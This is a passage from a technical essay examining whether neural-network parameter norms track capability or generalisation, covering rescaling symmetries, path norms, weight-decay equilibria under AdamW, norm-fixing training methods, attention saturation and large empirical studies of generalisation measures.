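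The same idea works in image classifiers, where *Data-Free Quantization Through Weight Equalization and Bias Correction* (2019) evens out the weight ranges of neighbouring layers. Afterwards, the small network MobileNetV2 scored 70.92% in 8 bits, against 71.57% at full precision. Newer methods tune the scaling factors more finely. Czakó, Kertész and Szénási (2026) learned them by training in *Trainable Smooth-Rotation Transforms with Learned Channel Scales for LLM Quantization* and reduced the error in selected layers of LLaMA-3.2-1B by 18.5% compared with their baseline.

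Two copies of the same model, prepared for different hardware, can therefore have different norms for reasons unrelated to their capabilities. A developer could use the same tools to meet a norm limit.

### The smallest norm among equivalent networks

One way to keep using the norm is to redefine it as the smallest norm that can be reached by rescaling the weights without changing the network's behaviour, rather than the norm of the weights as stored. All such rescaled copies of a network then have the same value.

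For a ReLU network with one hidden layer and one output, this minimum has a simple formula. Let hidden unit i have a vector of incoming weights bᵢ and an outgoing weight aᵢ. A square is never negative, so (|aᵢ| − ‖bᵢ‖)² ≥ 0, and expanding it gives

½(aᵢ² + ‖bᵢ‖²) ≥ |aᵢ|‖bᵢ‖.

The two sides are equal when |aᵢ| = ‖bᵢ‖. Multiplying bᵢ by √(|aᵢ|/‖bᵢ‖) and dividing aᵢ by the same factor always achieves this, and the right-hand side doesn't change because the factors cancel in the product. The minimum of ½Σ(aᵢ² + ‖bᵢ‖²) over these rescalings is therefore Σ|aᵢ|‖bᵢ‖. In the opening example, half the squared norm is 1 for the weights (1, 1) and 50.005 for (0.1, 10), but the minimum is 1 for both.

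Deeper networks have no such formula, because balancing one layer disturbs its neighbours. In *Equi-normalization of Neural Networks*, Stock, Graham and colleagues (2019) repeatedly go through the layers in turn, rescaling each unit's incoming and outgoing weights to equal length. They proved that this procedure converges to a single minimum from any starting point, provided every hidden unit has at least one incoming and one outgoing connection.

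Scale-invariant layers are a problem for this definition because their norms can be made arbitrarily close to zero without changing what they compute. In a transformer with query-key normalisation and a separate output layer, the trades described above can shrink nearly everything except the gate matrices, the output layer and some gains. One could fix the norm of each of those shrinkable matrices at 1 by convention, but then their norms would carry no information.

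### What the minimum measures

Even the minimum over rescalings is not yet a property of the function. The network ReLU(x) + 5·ReLU(x) − 5·ReLU(x) computes the same thing as ReLU(x), but its Σ|aᵢ|‖bᵢ‖ is 11 instead of 1. Savarese, Evron and colleagues (2019), in *How do infinite width bounded norm networks look in function space?*, took the minimum over all ReLU networks with one hidden layer that compute a given function, however many units they have. They left the biases out of the norm. For functions of a single input, half the minimum squared norm is

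max( ∫|f″(x)| dx, |f′(−∞) + f′(+∞)| ).

The integral is the total amount by which the slope of f changes from left to right. For a function made of straight pieces, it is the sum of the changes in slope at the kinks. Each hidden unit adds one kink, of size |aᵢbᵢ|. The integral is 1 for ReLU(x), whose slope goes from 0 to 1, and 2 for the absolute value of x, whose slope goes from −1 to 1. For a zigzag with 20 turns between slopes of 10 and −10, it is 400. The other term covers functions like f(x) = x, which has no kinks but still takes two hidden units to build, with values of |aᵢbᵢ| that add up to 2.

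So for these networks, the smallest possible norm measures how much the function bends. This partly supports the old intuition that small weights mean a simple function. But it doesn't measure whether the function is right, because −f bends exactly as much as f and so has the same minimum norm, just as flipping every sign left the norm unchanged in the 200-weight regression. The minimum norm would therefore pass the first test for a proxy but fail the second.

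Different functions can also have the same cost. Savarese and colleagues trained networks with 20 and 100 hidden units to fit the same ten points, with a very light penalty on the weights. Both reached the lowest possible cost, 4.35, but the two functions differed between the points. Connecting the points with straight lines also gives a cost of 4.35, because a gradual change in slope has the same cost as an abrupt one. *A Function Space View of Bounded Norm Infinite Width ReLU Nets* (2019) extends the result to functions of several inputs, where the formula is much more complicated.

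### When weight decay gets there

Training with an L2 penalty might make the separate minimisation over rescalings unnecessary. Any minimum of the total loss must be balanced, because otherwise a rescaling would lower the penalty without changing the rest of the loss.

The learning rate η and the penalty strength λ determine how quickly training balances the weights. Under gradient descent with very small steps, the gradient of the data loss changes a² and ‖b‖² by equal amounts, because scaling a up and b down by the same factor leaves that loss unchanged. Only the penalty changes the difference a² − ‖b‖², multiplying it by about 1 − 2ηλ per step. With η = 0.1 and λ = 0.0005, the difference halves about every 7,000 steps. Without a penalty, it stays at the value set by the random starting weights.

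The guarantee therefore holds only for a ReLU-type network trained with plain gradient descent, the same penalty on both layers and a long enough run. Even then it covers only rescalings, so a perfectly balanced network can still contain units that cancel each other. The argument doesn't apply to Adam-type optimisers, which developers usually use to train language models. Adam adjusts its steps for the size of the gradients, so fitting the data no longer changes the two layers' squared norms equally.

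Released models may already be close to the lowest norm these rescalings allow. A second paper by Kim, *Same Function, Different Gradients* (Kim, 2026), reports that balancing the paired matrices in eight public checkpoints took factors between 0.837 and 1.077. At 0.837, the norm of a pair is about 3% above the lowest value that rescaling by a single factor can reach. This is decent evidence that these symmetries are a loophole rather than a large source of noise among ordinary models, at least for the pairs Kim checked.

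Balance does matter if training continues. In *Same Function, Different Trajectory*, Kim unbalanced the matrix pairs of a partly trained model with 123.8 million parameters. Its loss on held-out text barely changed, but after further training its perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, was 3.78 points worse than an unaltered copy's. Periodic rebalancing, which is easy to do, brought it to within 0.02 points of the copy.

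### The path norm

Another way to remove the effect of rescaling is to measure products of weights. A path runs from one input to one output through one unit in each layer, and its value is the product of the weights along it. The L1 path norm is the sum of the absolute path values, and the L2 path norm is the square root of the sum of their squares. Any path through a hidden unit uses one of its incoming weights and one of its outgoing weights, so the factors c and 1/c cancel. The opening example has a single path with value ab, and both versions of the network have a path norm of 1.

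The small network introduced earlier has a first layer with rows (3, 0) and (4, 5), followed by two weights of 5. Its paths have values 15, 0, 20 and 25, so the L1 path norm is 60 and the L2 path norm is about 35.4. Multiplying the first row by 10 and dividing the weight after it by 10 raises the parameter norm from 10 to about 31 but leaves both path norms unchanged.

Listing the paths is impossible in a large network, but replacing every weight with its absolute value, feeding in all ones and adding up the outputs gives the same total. In the small network, the input (1, 1) gives (3, 9) after the first layer and 5 × 3 + 5 × 9 = 60 at the end.

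The path norm also improves on the product of the layer norms. If a layer's norm is its largest row sum of absolute weights, the small network's layers have norms of 9 and 10, with a product of 90. Tripling the first row and dividing the weight after it by 3 lowers the product to 60, the path norm. Gonon, Brisebarre and colleagues (2023) proved in *A path-norm toolkit for modern networks* that the path norm never exceeds such a product and that a suitable rescaling makes the two equal. They extended the path norm to networks with biases, pooling and connections that skip layers, and derived a generalisation bound from it.

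They then computed it for ResNets, a standard family of image classifiers, trained on about 1.27 million ImageNet photographs. For ResNet18, the smallest they tested, the bound is useful only if the L1 path norm is about 10 or less. The actual value was 1.3 × 10³⁰. For the larger ResNets, the value was too large for 32-bit arithmetic. The path norm also depends heavily on the exponent. ResNet18's L2 path norm is about 250, but using fourth powers instead of squares gives 0.0000072.

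Gonon and colleagues also pruned ResNet18, repeatedly removing its smallest weights and retraining the rest. After 19 rounds the L1 path norm had fallen to about 10¹⁷. For the first 11 rounds, the pruned networks were more accurate on new images than the original, even though each round cut the path norm by a factor of between about 3 and 10. Making a measure immune to rescaling does not make it track quality. (Later experiments give the path norm a mixed record as a predictor of the generalisation gap.)

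One possible reason is that the path norm counts the same information many times. A hidden unit with three inputs and two outputs has six paths but only five weights, and rescaling removes one degree of freedom, so the values of four paths determine the other two. For example, if p₁₁ is the path from input 1 to output 1, then p₂₂ = p₁₂ × p₂₁ / p₁₁. Zheng, Meng and colleagues (2018), in *Capacity Control of ReLU Neural Networks by Basis-path Norm*, built a norm from only such an independent set. It penalises large values, and also very small values for paths that appear in denominators, like p₁₁. They trained networks with two hidden layers of 16 to 8,192 units each on handwritten digits. Test error and their norm were both lowest at 512 units per layer, whereas as the networks got wider, the ordinary path norm kept falling and the parameter norm kept rising. One drawback is that their norm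 becomes infinite if a path in a denominator goes to zero, as could happen in a pruned network.

Neither version applies directly to current language models. Gonon and colleagues' toolkit does not cover attention, where the network multiplies computed values by other computed values instead of by fixed weights. Their bound also requires activations whose output scales by the same positive factor as their input. ReLU has this property, but the Swish used in gated feed-forward layers does not.

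## How the optimiser and weight decay set the norm

A scale-invariant layer computes the same function at any positive norm. The optimiser (the rule that turns gradients into weight changes), the learning rate, the weight decay and the number of steps determine its norm after training. In the simplest case, a short formula predicts this norm without using the data.

### Why gradient steps lengthen the weights

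Let w be the weights of a scale-invariant layer, taken as one vector. Making w slightly longer or shorter does not change the loss. The gradient g points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so it has no component along w and must be perpendicular to it. For a step of plain gradient descent, Pythagoras' theorem then gives

‖w − ηg‖² = ‖w‖² + η²‖g‖².

Only the direction of the weight vector w affects what the layer computes. Each step is perpendicular to w, so it makes w longer whether or not it improves the model. For example, if w is (3, 4), with length 5, a perpendicular step of length 1 increases the length to √26, or about 5.10, and turns w by about 11 degrees.

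A gradient step turns a weight vector less when the vector is longer. Doubling the length of w halves the gradient, because the same change of direction now takes twice the distance. The step is then half as long and the vector twice as long, so the step turns w by about a quarter of the original angle. Without weight decay, the norm keeps growing and slows learning much as a falling learning rate would.

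### The balance with weight decay

Gradient updates tend to lengthen the weights, and weight decay shortens them in proportion to their length, so at some length the two effects cancel. *Rotational Equilibrium* (Kosson, Messmer and Jaggi, 2023) calculates this length for several optimisers, including AdamW, a version of Adam. AdamW divides each weight's gradient by that gradient's recent root-mean-square size, so the size of a step hardly depends on the scale of the loss. Separately, it multiplies every weight by 1 − ηλ, where η is the learning rate and λ is the weight decay.

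Suppose a layer has C weights, and each gradient changes them by η times a vector whose entries have an RMS of 1. That vector has a squared length of C. If it is uncorrelated with the weights, then in an average step

- the gradient adds η²C to the squared norm, and
- weight decay removes about 2ηλ‖w‖².

These are equal when ‖w‖² = ηC/2λ. Dividing by C and taking the square root gives

RMS weight = √(η/2λ).

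A learning rate of 0.0003 and a decay of 0.1 give a root-mean-square weight of √0.0015, or about 0.039. Reducing the decay to 0.01 raises it to √0.015, or about 0.122. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, the corresponding Frobenius norms are about 159 and 502.

The formula has no term for the data, the loss or the gradient size. A layer whose gradients were pure noise would settle at the same RMS weight. Kosson and colleagues analysed this case, treating training as a random walk.

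Adam-type optimisers also use momentum, which spreads the effect of each gradient over many steps. At the common setting β₁ = 0.9, a single update has an RMS of only about 0.23η. Kosson and colleagues therefore add up everything that one gradient contributes to later steps. That total has an RMS of about η, so momentum does not change the balance.

The equilibrium norm depends on the ratio of the learning rate η to the weight decay λ, while the speed at which the weights turn depends on their product. Raising η tenfold and cutting λ tenfold makes the equilibrium norm ten times larger, while the weights turn just as fast. But accuracy still varied noticeably when Kosson and colleagues trained a small image classifier with different pairs of η and λ that had the same product. The biases have no weight decay, so a higher learning rate makes them change faster relative to the weights, and the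 early part of training also differs.

### Where the formula fails

The norm takes time to reach equilibrium. Under the random-walk assumptions, the gap between the squared norm and its equilibrium value halves every ln 2/(2ηλ) steps. With a learning rate η of 0.0003, this is about 11,600 steps at a weight decay λ of 0.1 and about 116,000 at 0.01. Kosson and colleagues trained a translation model whose decay was too low to have much effect before training ended, so its norm never reached equilibrium. Developers also usually lower the learning rate towards the end of training, which lowers the equilibrium norm, and the weights may not shrink fast enough to keep up.

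Most transformer layers are not fully scale-invariant, so their gradients can have a component along the weights. Kosson and colleagues found that this component acts like extra weight decay, positive or negative. In a GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters, the weight vectors still often rotated at close to the speed predicted for scale-invariant layers.

Adam rescales each entry of the gradient separately, so its step may not be exactly perpendicular to the weights, even in a scale-invariant layer. For example, the gradient (4, −3) is perpendicular to the weights (3, 4), but if Adam divides each entry by its absolute value, the result is (1, −1), which is not perpendicular to them. The formula still holds as long as such deviations average out.

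### T5 grew and OLMo shrank

Merrill, Ramanujan and colleagues (2020), in *Effects of Parameter Norm Growth During Transformer Training*, measured the norm at 104 checkpoints from the training of T5-base, a language model with 220 million parameters. They counted only the weights of its encoder, the half that reads the input, excluding the embeddings. The norm grew almost exactly in proportion to √t, where t is the number of training steps. It also grew in smaller transformers that they trained themselves, even with weight decay in its usual range.

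Steps perpendicular to the weights would explain why the norm grew in proportion to √t. If such steps all have the same length, each one raises the squared norm by the same amount. Steps pointing along the weights could have produced much faster growth, up to about e^√t with T5's learning-rate schedule. Merrill and colleagues measured the cosine of the angle between steps and weights, which is 0 for perpendicular vectors and 1 for parallel ones. The cosine rose to about 0.15 early in training and then fell to nearly 0.

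A cosine near 0 between a step and the weights w is only weak evidence that the step's component along w can be ignored, because steps are so short compared with w. If a step is a thousandth as long as w, a cosine of just 0.0005 adds as much to the squared norm as the perpendicular part does. The cosine can be ignored only if it is much smaller than that.

Merrill (2024), in *Investigating pretraining dynamics and stability with OLMo checkpoints*, reported the opposite trend in OLMo 7B 0724, a newer open language model from the Allen Institute for AI. Again leaving out the embeddings, he found that the RMS weight and the average absolute weight both fell steadily during training, while the ratio of the largest weight to the median kept rising. A few activations in the early layers also grew while typical ones shrank.

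Merrill lists weight decay, the learning-rate schedule, the optimiser and model size as possible reasons for the difference from T5. Under the equilibrium formula, weights that start below their equilibrium grow towards it and those that start above it shrink, while a falling learning rate lowers the equilibrium.

T5's norm grew and OLMo's shrank as both models learned to predict text. Ranking checkpoints from largest to smallest norm would put T5's most trained checkpoints first and OLMo's last.

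### Measuring the forces on the weights

Ding (2026), in *Weibull Weight-Scale Parameter Evolution under AdamW Training Dynamics*, measured what pushes the norm up and down at each step. If u is the AdamW update before multiplying by the learning rate, the squared norm changes by

−2η(w·u) + η²‖u‖² − 2ηλ‖w‖²,

apart from terms too small to matter. Ding calls the three parts alignment, injection and decay. Alignment is positive when the step points partly along the existing weights, and injection is the squared length of the step itself. Measuring them directly requires the optimiser's internal state, which developers rarely publish, so Ding trained transformers with 70 million parameters from scratch.

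In the first 5,000 steps, alignment made up 88–94% of the total size of the three forces, and injection made up about 4%. By step 20,000, alignment and decay were nearly equal, at about 50% and 49%, and the norm had almost stopped changing. The early pattern was the same across four random seeds and in a second architecture.

Momentum alone would produce most of the alignment that Ding reports. Ding interprets alignment as the learning signal and injection as noise, which would contradict the assumption that updates are uncorrelated with the weights. But when a gradient moves the weights, momentum repeats part of that move over the following steps. The weights already contain the first part of the move, so the later parts partly align with them. For completely random gradients with β₁ = 0.9, a short calculation attributes 94.7% of the growth to alignment and 5.3% to injection. Ding's shares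 at step 250, excluding decay, were 95.2% and 4.8%.

Ding's published settings allow a more direct test of the random-walk account. The learning rate η rises to 0.001 over 200 steps and then falls along a cosine curve to 0.0001, and the weight decay λ is 0.01. To predict the mean squared weight, one can start from the square of the RMS weight measured at step 250, then add η² and subtract 2ηλ times the current mean squared weight at every step.

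| Step | Measured RMS weight | Random-walk prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | 0.045 | 0.051 |
| 5,000 | 0.066 | 0.068 |
| 10,000 | 0.084 | 0.083 |
| 20,000 | 0.087 | 0.086 |

The prediction is about 13% too high at step 2,500 and within 3% from step 5,000 on. It uses the learning rate, the decay and the step count, but no information about the text or how well the model predicts it. The match does not prove that the updates were random. At step 20,000, alignment was about 33 times as large as injection. Momentum alone would make it 18 times as large, so by then momentum did not explain all of the push along the weights.

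The simple equilibrium formula does much worse than this step-by-step version. Ding divided the final weight scale by √(η/λ), using the learning rate at the end of training. For Ding's measure of scale, which is a little smaller than the RMS weight, the formula implies a ratio of about 0.57. A run with high decay had a ratio of 1.51, and the published Pythia-70M model had 0.22. The high-decay ratio is probably too high because the weights were still shrinking towards the new, lower equilibrium when training stopped.

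The training data may also matter. Pythia-70M, trained on a broad collection of text called the Pile, reached a peak weight scale of 0.035. Ding's own model of the same design, trained on Wikipedia articles, reached 0.069. Continuing to train the Pile model on Wikipedia raised its scale from 0.023 to 0.060. Ding calls this result exploratory because the runs also differed in how often they repeated the same text. If the effect is real, the norm depends partly on the training data, but Ding did not test whether it is related to skill.

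### One predictor, two very different norms

In scale-invariant networks, one can change the parameter norm at every training step without changing what the network computes at that step. Li and Arora showed in 2019 that an exponentially increasing learning rate can replace weight decay.

Let s = 1 − ηλ, so that ordinary training follows

w_{t+1} = s·w_t − η·g(w_t).

Now define a second set of weights, v_t = w_t/s^t. They point in the same direction as w_t, so the two networks give the same outputs. Dividing the equation by s^{t+1} gives

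v_{t+1} = v_t − (η/s^{t+1})·g(w_t).

Gradients shrink as the weights grow, so g(w_t) = g(v_t)/s^t. Substituting this in,

v_{t+1} = v_t − η·s^{−(2t+1)}·g(v_t).

This is training without weight decay, at a learning rate that grows exponentially. With η = 0.1 and λ = 0.0005, the second network's weights are about 148 times as long as the first's after 100,000 steps, and about 22,000 times as long after 200,000. The two networks have made the same predictions throughout. (Any parameters that are not scale-invariant keep their original learning rate and decay.)

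Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position*, proved a more general version in which the weight decay also varies over time, which lets them inflate the norm by any amount. They use it as a control in a wider audit of generalisation measures, since any measure that depends on the size of the weights will change even though the network's behaviour stays the same. The rescalings in the previous section act on a finished model, but here two developers could train normally from the same starting point, end up with the same function, and report norms that differ by a factor of thousands.

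### Training with the norm set in advance

Weight decay pulls every weight towards zero. Loshchilov (2023), in *Weight Norm Control*, replaces zero with a target chosen by the developer. After each gradient step, the optimiser applies

w ← w − k(1 − T/‖w‖)w,

where T is the target norm and k sets how firmly to enforce it. If the norm is 110, the target 100 and k = 0.01, the weights shrink by about 0.09%. If the norm is below the target, they grow. Ordinary weight decay is the case T = 0.

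Loshchilov compared weight decay with a target norm on a GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters. After 100,000 steps, both runs ended at the same norm, twice the starting value. The loss on held-out text was 2.902 with weight decay and 2.884 with the target norm, so the second model was measurably better even though both had the same architecture, training data and norm. In an earlier experiment, ordinary weight decay took 200,000 steps, twice as many, to reach 2.88.

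Kosson and colleagues also held the length of each neuron's weight vector at its random starting value, while controlling how fast the vector turned. In most of their tests this worked about as well as AdamW. The GPT-2 model had a loss of 3.18 with either method. The exception was the translation model that had never reached equilibrium. Its score fell from 34.6 to 20.0 with the original settings, then recovered to 34.7 after some tuning. The constrained weights have the same norm at the end of training as they had before it.

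nGPT, a transformer design published in 2024, builds a fixed norm into the architecture. It rescales the vectors that make up its weight matrices to length 1 after every training step. A matrix with 4,096 such vectors has a Frobenius norm of 64, however well or badly the model performs.

Newer optimisers constrain the updates. *Optimal Scaling Needs Optimal Norm* (Filatov, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes two, Muon and Scion. Developers have used Muon for models with up to a trillion parameters. In hidden layers, both optimisers adjust the gradient matrix so that all its stretching factors are equal, which fixes the spectral norm of each update. The weights can still grow, and they did when Filatov and colleagues ran Scion without weight decay. A weight decay of λ limits this growth. If each update has spectral norm η, weights that start with a spectral norm below 1/λ can never exceed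 it, because (1 − ηλ)/λ + η = 1/λ. With a decay of 0.1, the limit is 10.

If a developer fixes the norm before training, measuring it afterwards returns the configured value and gives no information about what the model learned. If the developer sets only a maximum, the norm can still vary below it.

### Saturation

Larger weights can change what a transformer computes. In an attention layer without query-key normalisation, multiplying the query and key weights by 10 multiplies every attention score by 100. Two tokens with scores of 1.0 and 0.9 receive 52% and 48% of the attention. After the change their scores are 100 and 90, and the first token receives more than 99.99%.

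Merrill and colleagues call the limit of this process a saturated network. They proved that if all the weights keep growing at the same rate, the network approaches its saturated form. In that form, each attention head attends only to the highest-scoring tokens and divides its attention equally among any that tie. Such a head can pick out one token or average over many, which is enough for some kinds of counting.

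Saturation reduces what some networks can represent. An LSTM, an older type of language model, can in principle keep a stack, a memory that helps match nested brackets, but a saturated LSTM does not have enough memory to do this. The limits of saturated transformers were less clear. Merrill and colleagues point to experiments in which transformers learned tasks that require counting but struggled with more complicated nesting, as one would expect if training pushes them towards saturation.

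To see how close real language models come to saturation, they multiplied all the weights by 1,000 and compared the internal activations before and after. A cosine similarity of 1 would mean the model was already fully saturated in direction. In the last layer, T5 and XLNet scored at least 0.9, and RoBERTa scored 0.65. Untrained models scored close to 0, except for T5.

This connects the norm to capacity, but growing weights push the network towards a poorer class of functions, whereas in the bounds larger weights allow a richer one. Saturation also does not track skill. The small models that Merrill and colleagues trained on limited text reached a similarity of 1.00, higher than the much larger pretrained models.

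The theorem also requires the parameters to grow uniformly and without limit. T5 roughly meets this condition over the period measured, but OLMo does not, because most of its weights shrink and a few grow. In models with query-key normalisation, growth in the query and key weights cannot sharpen attention.

### A norm that helps to choose the learning rate

Filatov and colleagues found a practical use during training for a norm of the output layer, which scores each possible next token. This norm is the largest score the layer can give any token when the layer's input has an RMS of 1. For a layer with d inputs, it equals √d times the largest L2 norm of any row of the layer's weight matrix.

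In a project of more than two thousand runs, researchers trained language models with many combinations of learning rate and batch size (the amount of text processed per step). For a model of 69 million parameters, the best combination always produced a final output norm of about 128, whether the model trained on 2 billion tokens or 137 billion. Making the model up to 12 times wider or 32 times deeper, with up to 1.3 billion parameters, changed the best value only a little, to about 170 across all sizes. The best value for a norm of the input layer also stayed about the same. A developer could therefore find the best norm on a small model and use it to rule out bad settings for a large one.

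Reaching that norm is necessary for the best loss but not sufficient. At every batch size, some learning rate brings the norm to 128, but only one combination of batch size and learning rate gives the lowest loss. The optimal norm also depends on the training recipe. With Adam, it was about 128 without momentum and about 2,000 with it. For Scion, removing some of the normalisation steps, including the one before the output layer, lowered it to about 8.

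These results support using a norm to check whether a training run has good settings, if the training recipe is known. They do not help compare the capabilities of finished models. The best norm is useful to developers because it stays nearly the same as models get larger and train on more text, the same changes that make them more capable. A well-tuned model with 69 million parameters has almost the same output norm as a well-tuned model with 1.3 billion, although the larger model predicts text better.

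## Tests of whether norms predict the generalisation gap

The parameter norm could still be a useful proxy if it predicted the generalisation gap among networks trained in ordinary ways. Several groups have tested this by training large numbers of image classifiers and checking whether networks with larger norms also had larger gaps. In the largest of these experiments, the parameter norm did little better than chance, and some related norms did much worse.

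### 2,187 networks with the same training loss

Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019), in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, varied seven hyperparameters: batch size, dropout, learning rate, depth, width, weight decay and optimiser. They used three values for each and trained a network on CIFAR-10 for each of the 3⁷ = 2,187 combinations. Including five repeats and a run on photographs of house numbers, they trained over 10,000 networks.

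Each run stopped when its training loss reached about 0.01. If every run had lasted the same number of steps, some networks would have fitted the training data more closely than others, and the training loss alone would have predicted much of the gap. The analysed networks classified over 99% of their training images correctly, so each network's gap is almost the same as its error rate on new images. This setting favours the norm, because a measure that predicts the gap also predicts which network is more accurate on new images.

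All the networks used batch normalisation, so the weights before each normalisation step could be rescaled without changing the network's output. Jiang and colleagues removed this freedom by folding each normalisation step into the preceding layer before computing any norms.

### Scoring a ranking

Suppose we have four networks and some measure that should be larger when the gap is larger.

| Network | Depth | Dropout | Gap (percentage points) | Measure |
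|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | shallow | no | 20 | 50 |
| B | shallow | yes | 16 | 60 |
| C | deep | no | 10 | 30 |
| D | deep | yes | 6 | 40 |

Kendall's τ is the average score over all pairs of networks, where a pair scores +1 if the network with the larger measure also has the larger gap, and −1 if it has the smaller gap. τ ranges from −1 for a reversed ranking to 1 for a perfect one, and is about 0 for a random ranking. In this example, the measure puts two pairs in the wrong order (A and B, C and D) and the other four in the right order, so τ = (4 − 2)/6 ≈ 0.33.

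That score is misleading, because the measure ranks networks correctly when only depth differs and incorrectly when only dropout differs. Jiang and colleagues therefore also compute Ψ, which compares only networks that differ in a single hyperparameter. The pairs that differ only in depth (A and C, B and D) have an average score of 1, and the pairs that differ only in dropout (A and B, C and D) have an average score of −1. Ψ is the average of these scores over the hyperparameters, which is 0 here. In the real experiment, a measure that ranked depths perfectly and was otherwise random would have τ = 0.362 but Ψ = 0.11.

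### The results

The last two columns show the scores when only depth or only dropout changes.

| Measure | τ | Ψ | Depth | Dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameter norm | 0.073 | 0.052 | 0.330 | −0.516 |
| Path norm | 0.373 | 0.311 | 0.934 | 0.270 |
| Spectral bound | −0.537 | −0.434 | −0.908 | −0.762 |
| Distance from initialisation | −0.263 | −0.341 | 0.526 | −0.833 |
| Magnitude-aware sharpness | 0.484 | 0.516 | 0.824 | 0.148 |

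If there are no ties, a τ of 0.073 means that the parameter norm ranked about 54% of pairs correctly. Jiang and colleagues tried to remove differences in training loss, but even the small differences that remained predicted the generalisation gap better, with a τ of 0.149.

The parameter norm scored only 0.124 when weight decay alone changed, although weight decay acts directly on the weights and more of it usually reduced the gap. Batch normalisation is a likely reason. When weight decay shrinks the weights before a normalisation step, the normalisation cancels the shrinking, and folding the normalisation into those weights removes the shrinking from the measured norm.

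The path norm, which multiplies weights along each route through the network, had a positive score for all seven hyperparameters. Its average score was 0.311, or about 0.21 without depth. Its score for the learning rate was only 0.049.

### Why some of the scores are negative

The spectral bound ranked only about 23% of pairs correctly, so reversing its ranking would have worked much better. The bound includes a product of spectral norms, which grows with depth if most layers have a norm above 1, but deeper networks in this experiment usually had smaller generalisation gaps.

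Jiang and colleagues also tested how much information each measure gives about the gap, ignoring the direction of the relationship. The spectral bound gave more than the other norms, so one could treat a large bound, rather than a small one, as evidence of a good network. However, most of that information disappeared once they took depth into account, so the bound adds little to a count of the layers, which anyone with the weights can make.

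Distance from initialisation, the L2 norm of the change in the weights during training, also had a correlation with the generalisation gap of the wrong sign, even among networks trained without weight decay. Some theories predict that networks that stay close to their initial weights generalise better. Here, higher learning rates usually gave smaller gaps and probably also moved the weights further.

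Dropout is the clearest case of the parameter norm and the generalisation gap moving in opposite directions. It sets a random fraction of a network's activations to zero at each training step, so that the network can't rely too heavily on any one. In these experiments, more dropout nearly always reduced the gap but tended to increase the norm. One explanation is that dropout slows learning, which gives the weights more time to grow. Networks with more dropout generally needed more steps to reach a given loss. Excluding dropout from the average raises the parameter norm's Ψ to about 0.15, which is still low.

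### Sharpness as a rival

The best measure in the 2019 experiment was a form of sharpness, which is how sensitive the training error is to changes in the weights. Computing it involves finding the largest change in the weights that keeps the training error at or below 10%. A network is sharp if this change is small.

The simplest version allows every weight to change by the same amount, which makes it vulnerable to rescaling. In the earlier network a·ReLU(bx) with a = b = 1, adding 0.01 to both weights raises the output by about 2%. Setting a = 0.001 and b = 1,000 gives the same function, but adding 0.01 to both weights then multiplies the output by about 11. The magnitude-aware version scales each change to the size of the weight, so a 1% increase in both weights raises the output by about 2% in either network.

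This version had a Ψ of 0.516, while ranking the networks by their true gaps plus random noise of 2 percentage points gave 0.487. The noisy ranking did better on τ, at 0.714 against 0.484. Sharpness is also more work to compute than a norm, since it requires the training data and a search over changes to the weights.

### Failures that averages hide

A measure that predicts the generalisation gap well on average can still be wrong every time in particular cases. Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues looked for such cases in *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (2020). They trained networks on CIFAR-10 and Street View House Numbers, and compared pairs of settings that differed in one respect, such as two layers against three. They trained ten networks per setting from different random seeds, which gives 100 pairs of networks per comparison. They discarded comparisons where the difference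 in the gap was too small to distinguish from noise.

One study tested 24 measures on about 1.6 million pairs of networks. Each measure had at least one comparison in which it predicted the wrong direction of change in the generalisation gap for every pair.

This is a harsh standard, since a measure fails it on one bad comparison among many. Dziugaite and colleagues use it as a starting point for finding where each measure works. Most measures, for example, correctly predicted that more training data would reduce the gap, but some norm-based ones increased with more data in small networks, as Nagarajan and Kolter also found. For a norm limit, though, the harsh standard seems about right, because a developer who wants a low number can choose the training settings, including ones where the measure is wrong.

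The two studies also differ on where norms work. Dziugaite and colleagues found that norm-based measures best predicted the effect of changing the learning rate, whereas sharpness predicted it far better than norms did in the 2019 study. When only depth changed, none of their measures did much better than chance on average on CIFAR-10, whereas the path norm had scored 0.934 in the 2019 study. Most networks in the 2019 study used dropout and theirs did not, and the ranges of settings also differed. So a norm that predicts the gap in one collection of small image classifiers may not do so in another trained on the same images.

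They give a simple example of how a norm can be correlated with error without affecting it. A support vector machine is a linear classifier that uses the shortest weight vector giving every training example a margin of at least 1. If the two classes are far apart, a short vector is enough, and the classifier is also likely to do well on new data. A small norm is then good evidence of a low error rate, but only because of the rule that produced the weights. Dividing the weights by ten after training lowers the norm and changes no prediction.

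### Why no formula is accurate everywhere

In *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found*, Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues (2023) proved a limit on what any formula, not only these 24, can achieve for overparameterised models, which can fit the training data in many different ways.

Suppose there are 1,000 photographs of two kinds of animal, and a network flexible enough to fit any assignment of labels to them. We train it on 500 of the photographs, and it labels all of those correctly. Consider two possibilities for the other 500:

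- The network's labels are all correct, so its error rate over the 1,000 photographs is 0.
- The true labels are coin flips, so the network gets about 250 of them wrong and its error rate is about 25%.

The trained network and its training data are the same in both cases, so a formula that uses only these must give the same estimate for both. The best compromise is 12.5%, which is wrong by 12.5 percentage points in each case. Gastpar and colleagues prove a general version of this, showing that the error is at least about 1/8 whenever the training set is no more than half the size of the largest set of inputs that the models can label in every possible way.

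The theorem rules out a formula that is accurate for every combination of data and training method. A formula could still be accurate for natural images, whose labels aren't random, when the network is trained with a standard optimiser. Gastpar and colleagues recommend that anyone who proposes a bound should state which data or training methods it is meant for. They think their result covers bounds that use Frobenius norms or path norms, but acknowledge that other researchers may disagree.

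Even a formula that takes into account which training method produced the network can't always estimate its error reliably. Any method that learns some tasks well must favour certain patterns. When the training data fit a favoured pattern, the method will return it, but the true rule may be a different one that also fits those examples. In one case with 11 possible labels, no formula can be relied on to estimate the error to within about 45 percentage points more than 60% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin flip between the two possible error rates.

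A held-out test set avoids this limit because, unlike the parameter norm, it supplies labels that the network did not train on.

### Changing the optimiser

Zhang and Louis ran a more direct test in 2025. If small changes to training leave a network's accuracy almost the same, a good measure shouldn't change much either. They trained the ResNet-50 image classifier on FashionMNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, and varied the optimiser and learning rate.

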